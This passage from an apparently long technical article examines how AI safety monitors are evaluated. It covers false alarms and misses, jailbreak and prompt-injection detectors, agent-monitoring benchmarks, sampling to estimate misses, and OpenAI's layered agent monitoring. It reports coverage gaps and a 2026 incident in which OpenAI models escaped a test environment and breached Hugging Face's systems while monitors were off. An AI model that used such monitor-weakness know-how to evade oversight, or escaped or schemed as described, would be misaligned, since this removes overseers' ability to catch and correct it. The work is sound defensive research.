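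The same experiment shows that better calibration can come with worse ranking. For all six models, the confidence stated on the 1-to-10 scale had a lower calibration error than the probability of the answer. But stated confidence was worse at identifying wrong verdicts. Hu measured this by handing more and more of the least confident verdicts to people and averaging the error rate among the rest. For OLMo-2-7B, using stated confidence cut the calibration error from 0.127 to 0.040 but raised this average error rate from 24.6% to 30.5%.

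A monitor that sends uncertain cases to people needs confidence scores that tend to be lower for wrong verdicts than for right ones. If people checked the less confident half of Qwen2.5-32B's verdicts, the error rate in the other half would be 4.4%, compared with 13.6% overall. For OLMo-2-7B, it would fall only from 32.2% to 24.7%.

### Changing the prompt

A reviewer's false-alarm rate also depends on how developers phrase the question. The models in Hu's test chose A to flag an item or B to leave it alone. When Hu swapped the two letters, Llama-3.1-8B's false-alarm rate on XSTest, a benchmark with harmless prompts that sound dangerous, fell from 97% to 33%. On the morality benchmark, Gemma-2-9B's false-alarm rate fell from 26% to 4%, but its miss rate rose from 6% to 46%.

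Yang and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt in AutoMonitor-Bench, the paired test of reviewers described in the first section. One asked only for a verdict, one also required quotations as evidence, and one included a few labelled examples. Each cell gives the miss rate, then the false-alarm rate.

| Reviewer | Verdict only | With evidence | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% / 32% | 25% / 50% | 18% / 48% |
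| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% / 41% | 13% / 53% | 22% / 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% / 36% | 7% / 58% | 11% / 46% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% / 39% | 20% / 36% | 30% / 29% |

Asking for evidence reduced misses for all four reviewers. It also reduced false alarms for Qwen3-14B but raised them for the other three, likely because a reviewer told to find suspicious passages will find some in harmless text too. Yang and colleagues conclude that a new prompt mostly trades one kind of error for the other. Even the lowest false-alarm rate in the table, 29%, would be unworkable on ordinary traffic unless harmless cases there are much easier than those in the benchmark.

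Training can have the same effect as a prompt. A small model trained on examples of answers that gave in to a user's mistaken suggestion missed little misbehaviour of almost any type, but it flagged between 64% and 93% of harmless samples. A monitor therefore needs a new threshold and a new test whenever its prompt or model changes, even if the traffic stays the same.

### No false alarms in calibration, many on new tasks

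In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) measured how a change in traffic affects an unchanged detector. The detector, DonkeyRail, monitors email agents that pass messages to one another, through which a planted instruction could spread. It compares each reply with the records the agent has read and raises an alarm if they share too much wording. Xiao counted a reply as bad if the next two agents in the chain both acted on a planted instruction, whatever the reply's wording.

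At its default threshold, the detector caught 11 of 19 bad replies from the model gpt-6-luna but also flagged 70 of its 192 legitimate replies. Another model, gpt-6.1-sol, never passed the instruction on, so it produced no bad replies to detect, but the detector still flagged 98 of its 192 legitimate ones.

Nearly all the false alarms occurred when a user had asked the agent to quote a record or reuse a template. For gpt-6-luna, the detector flagged 71% of these replies and 2% of the others. Half the test tasks involved such copying, so the overall rate was 36%. If only 5% of tasks involved it, the rate would be about 5.5%.

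Xiao then set a stricter threshold for each model, using 192 other legitimate replies. Each threshold was just above the fourth-highest score, so at most three of these replies could raise an alarm, and none did.

| Model | Alarms on calibration replies | Alarms on new legitimate replies | Bad replies caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 0 of 192 | 15 of 192 (7.8%) | 1 of 19 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 0 of 192 | 69 of 192 (35.9%) | None to catch |

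If the replies were independent, no alarms in 192 cases would put the true false-alarm rate below about 1.6% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. Both results on new tasks are far above that, so a lucky calibration sample could not then explain them.

The records were not fully independent, because Xiao generated them from 24 request templates, with eight records for each. The absence of alarms also suggests repetition, because it means the four highest scores were identical. Counting each template as one independent case raises the upper limit to about 12%. On this cautious count, sampling error might explain the 7.8%, but it still cannot explain the 35.9%.

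In an earlier run, the calibration and test replies came from the same templates, and the stricter threshold caused no false alarms in the test. This is further evidence that the new tasks caused the later false alarms. Xiao had changed both the request templates and the record format, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

The stricter threshold also removed ten of the eleven detections, because many bad replies shared less wording with the records than legitimate quotations did. The AUROC for separating gpt-6-luna's bad replies from its legitimate ones was only 0.64, so no threshold could have worked well for both.

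Xiao also found a mistake in the detector's published error rates. The developers' software estimated the rates at a threshold by interpolating between points on the ROC curve instead of counting alarms. The mistake affected all 21 published versions of the detector. One version had a reported false-alarm rate of 50.0%, but it had flagged only 23 of 1,500 harmless cases, or 1.5%. Developers can avoid this mistake by applying the threshold to every test case and counting the alarms.

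### Curated prompts and real users

Many developers set thresholds on curated collections of harmless prompts because these are clean and easy to get. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested whether such thresholds work on prompts from real users. The detectors look for *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Four use the watched model's internal values or gradients, and a simpler one uses perplexity. The detectors watched four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

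One detector was an activation probe trained on 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. The researchers set its threshold for 5% false alarms on 200 curated instructions, then measured the false-alarm rate on 500 harmless prompts from real users. They also set thresholds for 5% and 1% false alarms on about 1,000 other real-user prompts. Each cell gives the false-alarm rate on real users' prompts, then the average detection rate over twelve families of jailbreaks.

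| Watched model | Curated prompts, 5% target | Real-user prompts, 5% target | Real-user prompts, 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% / 95.4% | 4.0% / 70.5% | 1.2% / 36.3% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% / 88.0% | 3.0% / 68.3% | 0.4% / 41.6% |
| Mistral | 16.6% / 76.5% | 2.8% / 50.6% | 0.8% / 28.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% / 76.5% | about 5% / 40.3% | 1.2% / 18.8% |

The thresholds set on curated prompts gave two and a half to four times the intended rate of false alarms on new traffic. Their detection rates were high only because the thresholds were too low. For Llama-2, a developer who tested false alarms on curated prompts and detection on jailbreaks would have measured about 5% and 95%, and would have missed the actual false-alarm rate of 19.8%.

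With only 200 calibration prompts, the measured rate can differ from 5% by chance, but Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that chance would rarely push it above about 9%. Other detectors had the same problem as the probe. On a second collection of real conversations, thresholds set on curated prompts produced rates above 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model.

One cause is that real users' prompts are stranger and more suspicious than those in curated collections. Another possible cause, for the probe, is that some of its harmless training prompts came from the same curated collection as the calibration prompts. Even after the researchers removed duplicates, the remaining calibration prompts could score unusually low because they resembled the training data. Thresholds set on one collection of real-user prompts worked better on the other, though not perfectly.

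At the 1% target, no detector that used the model's internals had an average detection rate above 41.6%, although average AUROCs were as high as 0.962. For example, on one jailbreak family tested on Llama-2, MTK, another of the detectors, had an AUROC of 0.942 but caught only 11.4% of the prompts at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%. With a slightly lower threshold, it caught all of them at a false-alarm rate of 7.6%. Nearly all the prompts in this family scored higher than about 92% of harmless ones, which is enough for a high AUROC, but most fell just below the original threshold.

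MTK compares each prompt with 1,600 reference prompts, and the choice of these also affects what it catches. On Llama-3, it caught 0.2% of attacks from the same family. After the researchers replaced 200 malicious reference prompts with others resembling that family and set the threshold again, it caught 100%, but its average detection rate on the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change reduced detection of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5% and did not improve detection of the intended one. Developers who add a newly discovered attack to a detector's reference data therefore have to test it again on the old attacks. The study used only published jailbreaks, and an attacker who adapted them to the detector could probably evade it more often.

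### From 8% rogue runs to one in ten thousand

Even a reviewer with much lower error rates can raise mostly false alarms when misbehaviour is rare. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on simulated runs of coding agents. In a "rogue" run, the agent at some step starts doing something unauthorized, such as sending secrets to an outside server. GPT-4.1-mini, prompted to act as a reviewer, checked each step before the agent carried it out. It caught 103 of 108 rogue runs (95.4%) and raised false alarms on 6 of 108 clean ones (5.6%).

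In the benchmark's largest test set, 8.1% of runs are rogue. At this base rate, the formula gives a precision of about 60%, which the researchers call a dramatic improvement over the 8.9% of a monitor that matches fixed patterns. The 60% is a projection from the 216 runs, not a count of alarms on the larger set. Six false alarms in 108 runs are compatible with an actual false-alarm rate anywhere from 2.6% to 11.6%, which puts the precision between about 42% and 77%.

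The same reviewer did much worse on a larger set of 1,278 runs, where it caught 62% of rogue runs and raised false alarms on 36.4% of clean ones. Felicia and colleagues trust the smaller set more because its runs came from templates that nobody had used during development. Reused templates may explain why the pattern-matching monitor raised fewer false alarms on the larger set, but not why the reviewer raised so many more. The table shows the precision each pair of detection and false-alarm rates gives at lower base rates.

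| Share of rogue runs | Precision with rates from the 216 runs | Precision with rates from the 1,278 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 8.1% | 60% | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.7% | 0.17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17% | 0.017% |

If one run in 10,000 is rogue, a person would check about 580 alarms to find one rogue run at the better pair of rates. A reviewer based on o4-mini caught 88% of the rogue runs and raised one false alarm on the 108 clean runs. Those rates would reduce the number of alarms to about 105, but the false-alarm rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm.

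The study also recorded when each alarm came. The pattern-matching monitor, which has 847 rules, caught 86% of rogue runs, but on average its alarm came five steps before the agent did anything wrong. Only 23% of its detections came on the step where the misbehaviour began or in the next three, compared with 24% for alarms at random times. The figure for the GPT-4.1-mini reviewer was 89%. An alarm that comes before any misbehaviour is a false alarm, but the usual count treats it as a detection.

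### When the labels are uncertain

All these error rates depend on labels, and whether a message is harmful or an agent has broken a rule is often debatable. Hu had two language models relabel 150 items. Their agreement with the original labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.89 and 0.87. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, 0.89 corresponds to disagreement on between 5% and 6% of items.

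As with the mislabelled ImageNet photographs, this limits how low a false-alarm rate the benchmark can confirm. The measured rates of 4.8% for Llama Guard 3 and 3.8% for ShieldGemma are no higher than the rate of disagreement, so wrong labels could account for much of them. On one of the benchmarks, kappa between the labels and each of the two language models was only 0.68 and 0.61, but it was 0.91 between the models themselves. That suggests the labels are at fault, although two language models can also make the same mistake.

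Label errors distort test results more when harmful messages are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million messages are harmful, and labellers mark all of them as harmful, along with 1% of the harmless ones. The test then contains 10,990 messages labelled harmful, of which 9,990 are harmless. A perfect detector would flag only the other 1,000, so it would appear to miss 91% of the harmful messages.

Audits have found such errors in existing benchmarks. Guo and colleagues examined cases where Jev confidently disagreed with the label, and found faulty scoring in three benchmarks. In four others, the labels depended on information the detector did not receive. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that an automatic judge had rated harmful and found that only three gave practical help with something harmful. They therefore counted how many jailbreak prompts a detector caught, which does not show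 how much harm it prevented.

A label can also be consistent but measure the wrong thing. The text-similarity detector's developers tested it on cases whose labels matched the presence of a fixed phrase, and its AUROC was 0.998. When Xiao instead labelled gpt-6-luna's replies to planted instructions by whether the next two agents acted on them, the detector's AUROC was 0.72. The two tests used different data, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

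Benchmark developers can avoid doubtful labels by leaving out doubtful cases. In the category for gaming the evaluation, Yang and colleagues counted an answer as misbehaviour only if two experts agreed. This makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also makes the test easier than real traffic, where a monitor has to classify borderline cases.

Some cases can't be labelled correctly from the text alone. Sending a customer's contact details to a colleague may be allowed at one company and forbidden at another, even if the messages are identical. Xiao built 64 such pairs, in which only the policy differed. A detector given only the text must label both cases in a pair the same way, so it gets exactly half of the 128 cases right. Checking the policy as well gave the right answer in all 128.

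## A production audit in which almost every alarm was false

MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools help teachers plan lessons and give students feedback, uses language models to check its products' output. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how this monitor's false alarms came to outnumber its real ones and how the company reduced them.

The monitor has 21 detectors, called *evaluators*. Each is a general-purpose language model with a written rubric for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student's crisis, giving excessive praise or breaking off mid-answer. An evaluator reads a response, often without the rest of the conversation, and returns a pass or a fail with an explanation. A separate system moderates live conversations. A flag from an evaluator only puts the response in a queue for analysts, who decide whether the product needs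 to change.

Many of these flags were unreliable. When a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy evaluator, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day, and the team had to spend time confirming that the product was not at fault. The team also had a second language model re-examine all 140,000 failures from 2.5 million evaluations over six months, and it did not confirm 94% of them. This is a disagreement between two models, so it does not prove that 94% of the flags were false.

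### Checking 4,002 flags

The team tested the 21 evaluators on Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to 2,482 invented requests from teachers and students, most of them designed to be difficult. Every evaluator judged every answer, producing 52,122 verdicts, 4,002 of them flags. The evaluator for shallow explanations flagged 55% of the answers, and the one for AI-style writing flagged 44%. Together, these two produced about three fifths of all flags.

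The team used fixed rules to dismiss flags whose explanation contradicted the verdict and to group common spurious complaints. People assessed the rest. Only 24 flags were correct, so 99.4% were false. These flags came from the invented requests, not from production traffic.

The team then made three changes:

- **Repeated runs.** Most evaluators now judge a response up to three, four or five times, and it enters the main queue only if every run fails it. The first pass ends the process, so most responses still need only about one run.
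- **A choice of model.** The team picked one of three language models for each evaluator.
- **Stricter rubrics.** Many rubrics now reserve a fail for clear, serious cases. The old rubric for excessive praise could fail a response for three phrases of praise close together. The new one requires at least five, and the praise must also be plainly excessive and crowd out the educational content.

| | Before | After |
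|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| True flags | 24 | 43 |
| False flags | 3,978 | 45 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

The two columns are not fully comparable, because people checked all 88 later flags by hand, while fixed rules dismissed some of the earlier ones. If those rules wrongly dismissed real failures, the old precision was higher than 0.6%, and the rise from 24 to 43 true flags may be partly due to the change in checking. But the old precision would reach 5% only if the rules had dismissed about 176 real failures.

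The improvement was also uneven. Thirty of the 43 true flags came from the two evaluators that look for malformed and truncated answers, which raised no false flags. Among the other evaluators, only 13 of 58 flags were true, or 22%. (The paper contradicts itself about the 20 flags for incomplete answers, calling them false in the text and true in a table caption. They cannot all be true, because with the other 30 that would make 50.)

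### What the test could not measure

Rohlfs and colleagues did not test the changes in every combination (a *factorial ablation*), so they cannot say how much each contributed. In an early trial on three evaluators, going from one run to three with the same rubric cut flags by about 40%. If the runs had made independent mistakes, using three would have cut a 2% false-alarm rate to 0.0008%, so the runs must mostly have made the same mistakes. The readability evaluator went from flagging 11.3% of answers to flagging none, using only a single run. Based on the team's records, the new rubrics seem to have made the most difference.

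The team also had no held-out test set and chose the new settings by their results on the same 2,482 cases, so the evaluators will probably do somewhat worse on new ones. Because the cases are synthetic, they may lack failures that occur in real use, such as culturally specific ones. Real failures were too rare in samples of production traffic for the team to measure rates there. Precision depends on how common failures are, so it could be well below 48.9% in production.

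Stricter evaluators may miss more failures. If a single run catches a borderline failure 90% of the time, five independent runs will all catch it only 59% of the time. The team guarded against this with 570 synthetic cases of severe failure. The new evaluators caught all of them, while the old ones had each caught between 73% and 100%.

This is weaker evidence than it seems because the team had rejected settings that missed too many of these cases and had left borderline failures out of the set. Some evaluators also had very few cases, and even one that caught 12 out of 12 could have a true detection rate as low as 73.5%. Rohlfs and colleagues present the result as a check on severe failures, not as an estimate of recall.

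Nobody labelled the roughly 52,000 verdicts without a flag, so the number of ordinary failures the evaluators miss is unknown. The old flags offer a partial check, because if the new evaluators no longer flag one of the 24 failures confirmed earlier, that is a known miss.

### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*. It arises when a test's result influences which patients get the definitive examination. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with an invented cancer-screening programme for 500 people.

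| Scan result | People | Biopsied | Found to have cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But doctors biopsied three quarters of the people with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal ones. Scaling up both groups to include the people who weren't biopsied gives about 67 cancers with an abnormal scan and 50 with a normal one, so the scan detects about 57% of cancers. The statisticians Begg and Greenes introduced this correction.

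If doctors had taken no biopsies after normal scans, they would have found no missed cancers, and the scan would have appeared to catch every one. Similarly, a monitoring team that reviews only flagged cases can measure precision, the share of alarms that were right, but can't tell how many cases the monitor missed.

When reviewers find only a few misses, each one changes the corrected detection rate a lot. The rate is 77% if the 40 biopsies find two cancers instead of five, 87% if they find one, and 100% if they find none. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical-cancer test that reported a corrected detection rate of 100% because it had found no missed cases. One missed case would have reduced the rate to 70%.

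### Estimating misses from a random sample

The remedy is to review a random sample of unflagged cases as well, as OpenAI does with traffic from its own agents. Each miss in the sample then stands for many others. If reviewers find m misses among n of the N unflagged cases, and T flags are correct, then

estimated misses = m × N/n

estimated recall = T / (T + estimated misses)

Suppose a monitor checks 1,000,000 interactions and flags 1,000, of which 500 are bad. Reviewers also check 5,000 of the 999,000 unflagged interactions and find two bad ones. Each checked interaction represents about 200 unflagged ones, so the monitor missed an estimated 400 bad interactions and its recall is 500/900, or about 56%.

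That estimate rests on only two cases. For two bad cases in 5,000 reviews, the exact 95% interval is about 0.005% to 0.144%, or 48 to 1,443 misses. Recall could therefore be anywhere from about 26% to 91%. To narrow this to roughly ten percentage points either side, reviewers would have to find about 23 misses, which would take nearly 60,000 reviews. At two minutes each, that is almost 2,000 hours.

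Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, compared nine ways to calculate such an interval for searches of legal documents. Those based on a bell curve were often badly wrong when misses were rare, and one put the upper limit of a team's recall in a 2009 evaluation at 107%. Webber recommends a method based on the beta-binomial distribution, which gives about 28% to 86% in the example above. This interval is narrower than the exact one because it aims for 95% confidence on average, while the exact interval guarantees at least 95%.

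Webber also warns that evaluators who report only the single best estimate have an incentive to review fewer interactions. If the monitor had missed 400 interactions, a sample of 500 would have an 82% chance of containing none of them, in which case the estimated recall would be 100%.

### Reviewers make mistakes too

A few wrong labels can distort this estimate, as they can the miss rates in the previous section. If reviewers wrongly label one harmless interaction in 1,000 as bad, they will add about five false misses to the two real ones, and estimated recall will fall from 56% to 26%. A second review of every apparent miss removes most of these errors and takes little time, because there are only a handful to check.

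Reviewers can also overlook bad cases. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, allow for this when calculating how many transcripts to check. If the reviewer never overlooks a flaw, 60 clean transcripts are enough to conclude, by the rule of three, that fewer than 5% have one. Mohl and colleagues calculated that about 75 are needed if people catch 80% of flaws, and about 120 if a language model catches half. In general, the upper limit on the share of bad cases after n clean reviews is about 3/(ns), where s is the fraction of bad cases that the reviewer catches.

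If reviewers overlook the same share of flagged and unflagged bad cases, the errors cancel out in the recall estimate, but if they can see the flags and search flagged cases more carefully, the estimate will be too high. If reviewers in the example caught every bad flagged case but only 80% of the unflagged ones, the monitor would have missed about 500 bad interactions, not 400. Hiding the flags from reviewers avoids this. In the final test, Mohl and colleagues let reviewers see the language model's findings, which helped the reviewers recognize flaws they might not have found alone but could also have influenced their judgment.

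A language model could review far more cases than people can, but its false alarms would hide the misses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects for a model's errors by measuring them on cases that people have also labelled. If the model has detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, and it labels a share p of the cases as bad, the standard correction is

true share = (p − f) / (d − f)

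With a 1% false-alarm rate, the model would wrongly flag about 50 of the 5,000 sampled interactions, give or take 7. Because of that variation, subtracting 50 from the number of flags would not show whether the sample contained two bad interactions or ten. The false-alarm rate is also an estimate, so *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that researchers report the model's error rates with confidence intervals and justify their choice whenever they apply the same rates to different monitored systems.

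### Reviewing more cases near the threshold

Many misses may have scores just below the alarm threshold, so reviewers can find more of them by sampling that region more heavily. The estimate stays correct as long as they weight each miss by the number of cases it represents.

Suppose 10,000 of the unflagged interactions in the example have scores near the threshold. Reviewers check 2,500 of these and 2,500 of the other 989,000. Each miss they find near the threshold then counts as 4 misses in the estimate, and each miss they find elsewhere counts as about 396. The table shows the standard deviation of the estimated number of misses when the true number is 400.

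| Misses near the threshold | 5,000 reviews at random | Half the reviews near the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 380 | 282 | 95 |
| 300 | 282 | 201 |
| 200 | 282 | 282 |
| 40 | 282 | 377 |

The new plan is much better if nearly all the misses are near the threshold, but worse if fewer than half are. A detector that gives low scores to a whole class of attacks could easily be in the last row.

The plan also does little to rule out a very low recall. With 300 misses near the threshold and 100 elsewhere, the 2,500 reviews of low-scoring interactions would find no misses 78% of the time. The estimated total would then be about 300 misses, and the estimated recall would be 63%. But by the rule of three, there could be almost 1,200 misses among the low-scoring interactions, and recall could be as low as 25%.

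Instead of using two groups, developers can give every case its own chance of selection. If qᵢ is the probability of choosing case i on each draw, and zᵢ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the estimate from n draws is

estimated misses = (1/n) Σ zᵢ/qᵢ

This is *importance sampling*. Every case that could be a miss needs some chance of selection, and a miss with a very small qᵢ can dominate the estimate. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) reduces this problem by dividing the cases into groups, such as by predicted category, and then using importance sampling within each group.

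They tested both methods by estimating the error rates of classifiers whose errors they already knew. The table gives each method's efficiency compared with plain random sampling. An efficiency of 8 means the estimate is about as accurate as one from a random sample eight times as large.

| Data | Error rate | Cases labelled | Importance sampling | With groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.99% | 100 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
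| Proprietary data | 0.44% | 500 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Digits (a smaller set) | 3.8% | 80 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Credit defaults | 18.9% | 500 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Breast cancer | 2.5% | 50 | 0.92 | 1.65 |

The gains were large where the classifier's scores predicted its errors well. On the breast-cancer data, where the scores predicted errors poorly, importance sampling alone did worse than random sampling. Adding groups usually helped, though not on the smaller digits dataset. These results were selected from a search over many settings, and an operator without labels could not know in advance which setting would work best.

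### When nobody may read the traffic

All these methods need someone to read a sample of the traffic, which privacy rules or contracts may forbid. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested whether a second model could estimate the accuracy of a guard model, or *guardrail*, without any labels from that traffic. This *correctness model* receives a prompt and the guardrail's decision, and predicts whether the decision is correct. It learns from labelled prompts from other sources.

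The researchers used 13 public datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, other attacks and harmless prompts. They held out each dataset in turn, prepared the correctness model on the other twelve, and tested it on the held-out one. The table gives average accuracy over the 13 tests for three guardrails. A correctness model that always answers "correct" would also get the scores in the second column.

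| Guardrail | Guardrail's accuracy | GPT-5.4 with ten examples, best version | Phi-4, fine-tuned | Small network, fingerprints only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 58% | 84% | 73% | 59% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 69% | 83% | 76% | 72% |

The last column is for services where not even a model may read the prompts. The method used there receives only a "fingerprint", a string of 3,072 bits that preserves some of the prompt's meaning and has noise added. It did little or no better than assuming that the guardrail is always right.

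GPT-5.4 did much better on average, but its results varied widely between datasets. For Qwen3Guard, the version in the table improved on the guardrail's accuracy in only 6 of the 13 datasets. The guardrail has only two possible answers, so predicting that one is wrong amounts to choosing the other. A correctness model that is right 84% of the time is therefore also an 84% accurate guardrail. Much of GPT-5.4's advantage may come from being better at judging prompts, in which case it would help less with a guardrail as capable as itself.

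An operator could estimate a guardrail's overall accuracy by averaging the correctness model's probabilities over all the guardrail's decisions. This works only if the probabilities are right on average for the new traffic. They were not reliable enough in these tests, where the lowest expected calibration error was 0.206. With an error that large, a guardrail that is right 69% of the time could appear right almost 90% of the time. The GPT-5.4 versions gave only verdicts, so the researchers could not test their probabilities. Faulkner and colleagues conclude that the method is useful for ranking decisions but not necessarily for estimating a guardrail's accuracy.

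The rankings did contain useful information. An operator could have accepted only the 24% to 36% of decisions, depending on the guardrail, that the best correctness model rated most likely to be right, and at most 10% of those would have been wrong. But the researchers needed the test labels to find the cut-off that gave this error rate, and an operator without labels would not know where to set it.

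If people are allowed to read even a small sample of decisions, the correctness model can help choose which ones. They can review more of the decisions the model rates as doubtful and use importance sampling to correct for the uneven selection. Poorly calibrated probabilities would then make the estimate less precise but would not bias it.

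## OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents: replays, random samples and monitors that were off

OpenAI can read what its employees' coding agents do, so it can check its monitor in ways that many operators can't because of privacy rules. In March 2026, the company published figures from five months of monitoring these agents. IT Brief Australia reported that the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff had deliberately provoked misbehaviour to test the system. None triggered a highest-severity alert, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. The monitor also flagged every case that employees reported separately, along with others that might have gone unnoticed.

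These figures show that the false-alarm rate at moderate severity was low. Even if there were only 20 million sessions and all 1,000 alerts were false, the rate would be 1 in 20,000. The figures are much weaker evidence about how often the monitor missed something it should have flagged.

### Agreement with employee reports

Employees report the misbehavior they notice, which tends to be conspicuous, and a monitor is likely to catch the same cases. Suppose agents misbehave in 1,000 sessions, conspicuously in 100 and subtly in 900. Employees report 20 of the conspicuous cases. The monitor flags all 100 conspicuous cases and 90 of the subtle ones. It has flagged every reported case, but its detection rate is 19%. The share of reported cases that the monitor flags would be a fair estimate of its detection rate only if employees were as likely to report a subtle case as a conspicuous one.

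The number of reports matters too. If employees reported ten cases and the monitor flagged all ten, its miss rate on cases of that kind could still be as high as 26%.

The lack of top-severity alerts is no more reassuring, because a scheming agent would try to look normal.

### Evaluations without monitors

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack. It explains in its technical report on the incident that it had disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true capabilities. Its misalignment monitors were also off during these tests, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026).

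OpenAI took more than a week to notice the escape attempts. According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, the first attempts came as early as July 9, and the break-in at Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to 13. OpenAI employees found clues in internal logs only on the weekend of July 18 and 19, after Hugging Face had published an account of the attack.

This was a failure of monitoring coverage. Detector scores such as miss rates and AUROCs could not have revealed it, because they measure performance only on the cases a detector receives. The detectors may have been good enough, since OpenAI claims in the technical report that its production guardrails would have classified the incident as unsafe.

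A monitor that receives almost all activity can still miss many bad cases if they are concentrated in the part it doesn't receive. Suppose a monitor receives 99% of activity and catches 90% of the bad cases it receives. If half of all bad cases occur in the missing 1%, the monitor catches only 45% of the total. Hacking tests with safeguards disabled are an obvious place for bad cases to concentrate.

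According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI now monitors all internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. It also monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training in which a model earns rewards for its results) of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. For somewhat weaker models, it monitors most workloads.

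A monitor may also not receive all the traffic it is supposed to. METR and Redwood Research, two safety nonprofits, found such gaps in their review of OpenAI's system as it stood in July, and they had not verified the company's fixes when they published a summary in October, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

Monitoring of outside customers is narrower. OpenAI monitors their use of tools with models above its critical threshold for hacking ability, but Diario TI notes that requests through the Chat Completions programming interface are exempt. The monitor may also have less context when OpenAI has promised not to retain a customer's data.

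### Four layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the expanded internal system, which has four layers. The early layers use little computing power, and the later ones use more on whatever still looks suspicious.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which OpenAI tuned to catch as much as possible, accepting more false alarms. The company is still testing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends a random 5% of the traffic they clear to the next layer. Frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic go straight to that layer. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* attributes this to the probes' sensitivity.

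Layer 1 is a language model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for deception, unauthorized actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. For frontier training and Codex, it runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarizes its earlier work to make room for more. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, which would limit how long an agent can work without review.

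Layer 2 is an investigating agent that can read the watched agent's whole history and run code in isolation to examine evidence. One version looks for security incidents that need a response, and another looks for behaviour worth studying. For sensitive workloads, Layer 3 then compares the transcript with network logs and other outside records before it alerts a person. For other workloads, the security version of Layer 2 can alert people directly.

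The table follows a million stretches of agent activity, 100 of them bad, through a workload that skips Layer 3. The rates are invented. The probes catch 95% of bad cases and flag 10% of harmless ones. The reviewer's rates are 90% and 1%, and the investigator's are 95% and 5%.

| Stage | Bad cases | Harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| All activity | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged by the probes | 95 | 99,990 |
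| Added by the random 5% | 0.25 | 44,996 |
| Flagged by the reviewer | 85.7 | 1,450 |
| Sent to a person | 81.4 | 72 |

More than half of the alerts that reach a person are real, compared with about 1% if the reviewer worked alone. But every layer must flag a case before it reaches a person, so the detection rate falls to 81%. People will also see more false alarms if the layers tend to make the same mistakes, as MagicSchool's repeated runs did.

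OpenAI's live monitoring system still raises too many false alarms for staff to respond around the clock. Only alerts from frontier training can page staff at any hour, Diario TI reports. Alerts from other workloads can page them only during business hours, and OpenAI has turned paging off for internal Codex traffic. Where paging is on, high-priority alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes. In August, OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored, according to SecurityWeek.

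### What the random 5% can measure

The random sample adds almost nothing to detection. In the example, it makes up nearly a third of the reviewer's work but adds an average of only 0.25 bad cases to the review. It is more likely to catch repeated misbehaviour. If an agent misbehaves in 20 stretches that all get past the probes, and each independently has a 5% chance of being sampled, there is a 64% chance that the sample includes at least one.

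The sample is more useful for measuring how much the probes miss. Each bad case in it represents 20 in the cleared traffic, by the same weighting as in the previous section. Three bad cases would suggest about 60 misses, with a 95% range from about 12 to 175.

If the sample contained no bad cases, OpenAI could conclude with 95% confidence that the probes had missed fewer than 59, however much traffic they had cleared. This is because, if the probes had missed M bad cases, the chance that the sample contained none of them would be 0.95ᴹ, which drops below 5% when M reaches 59.

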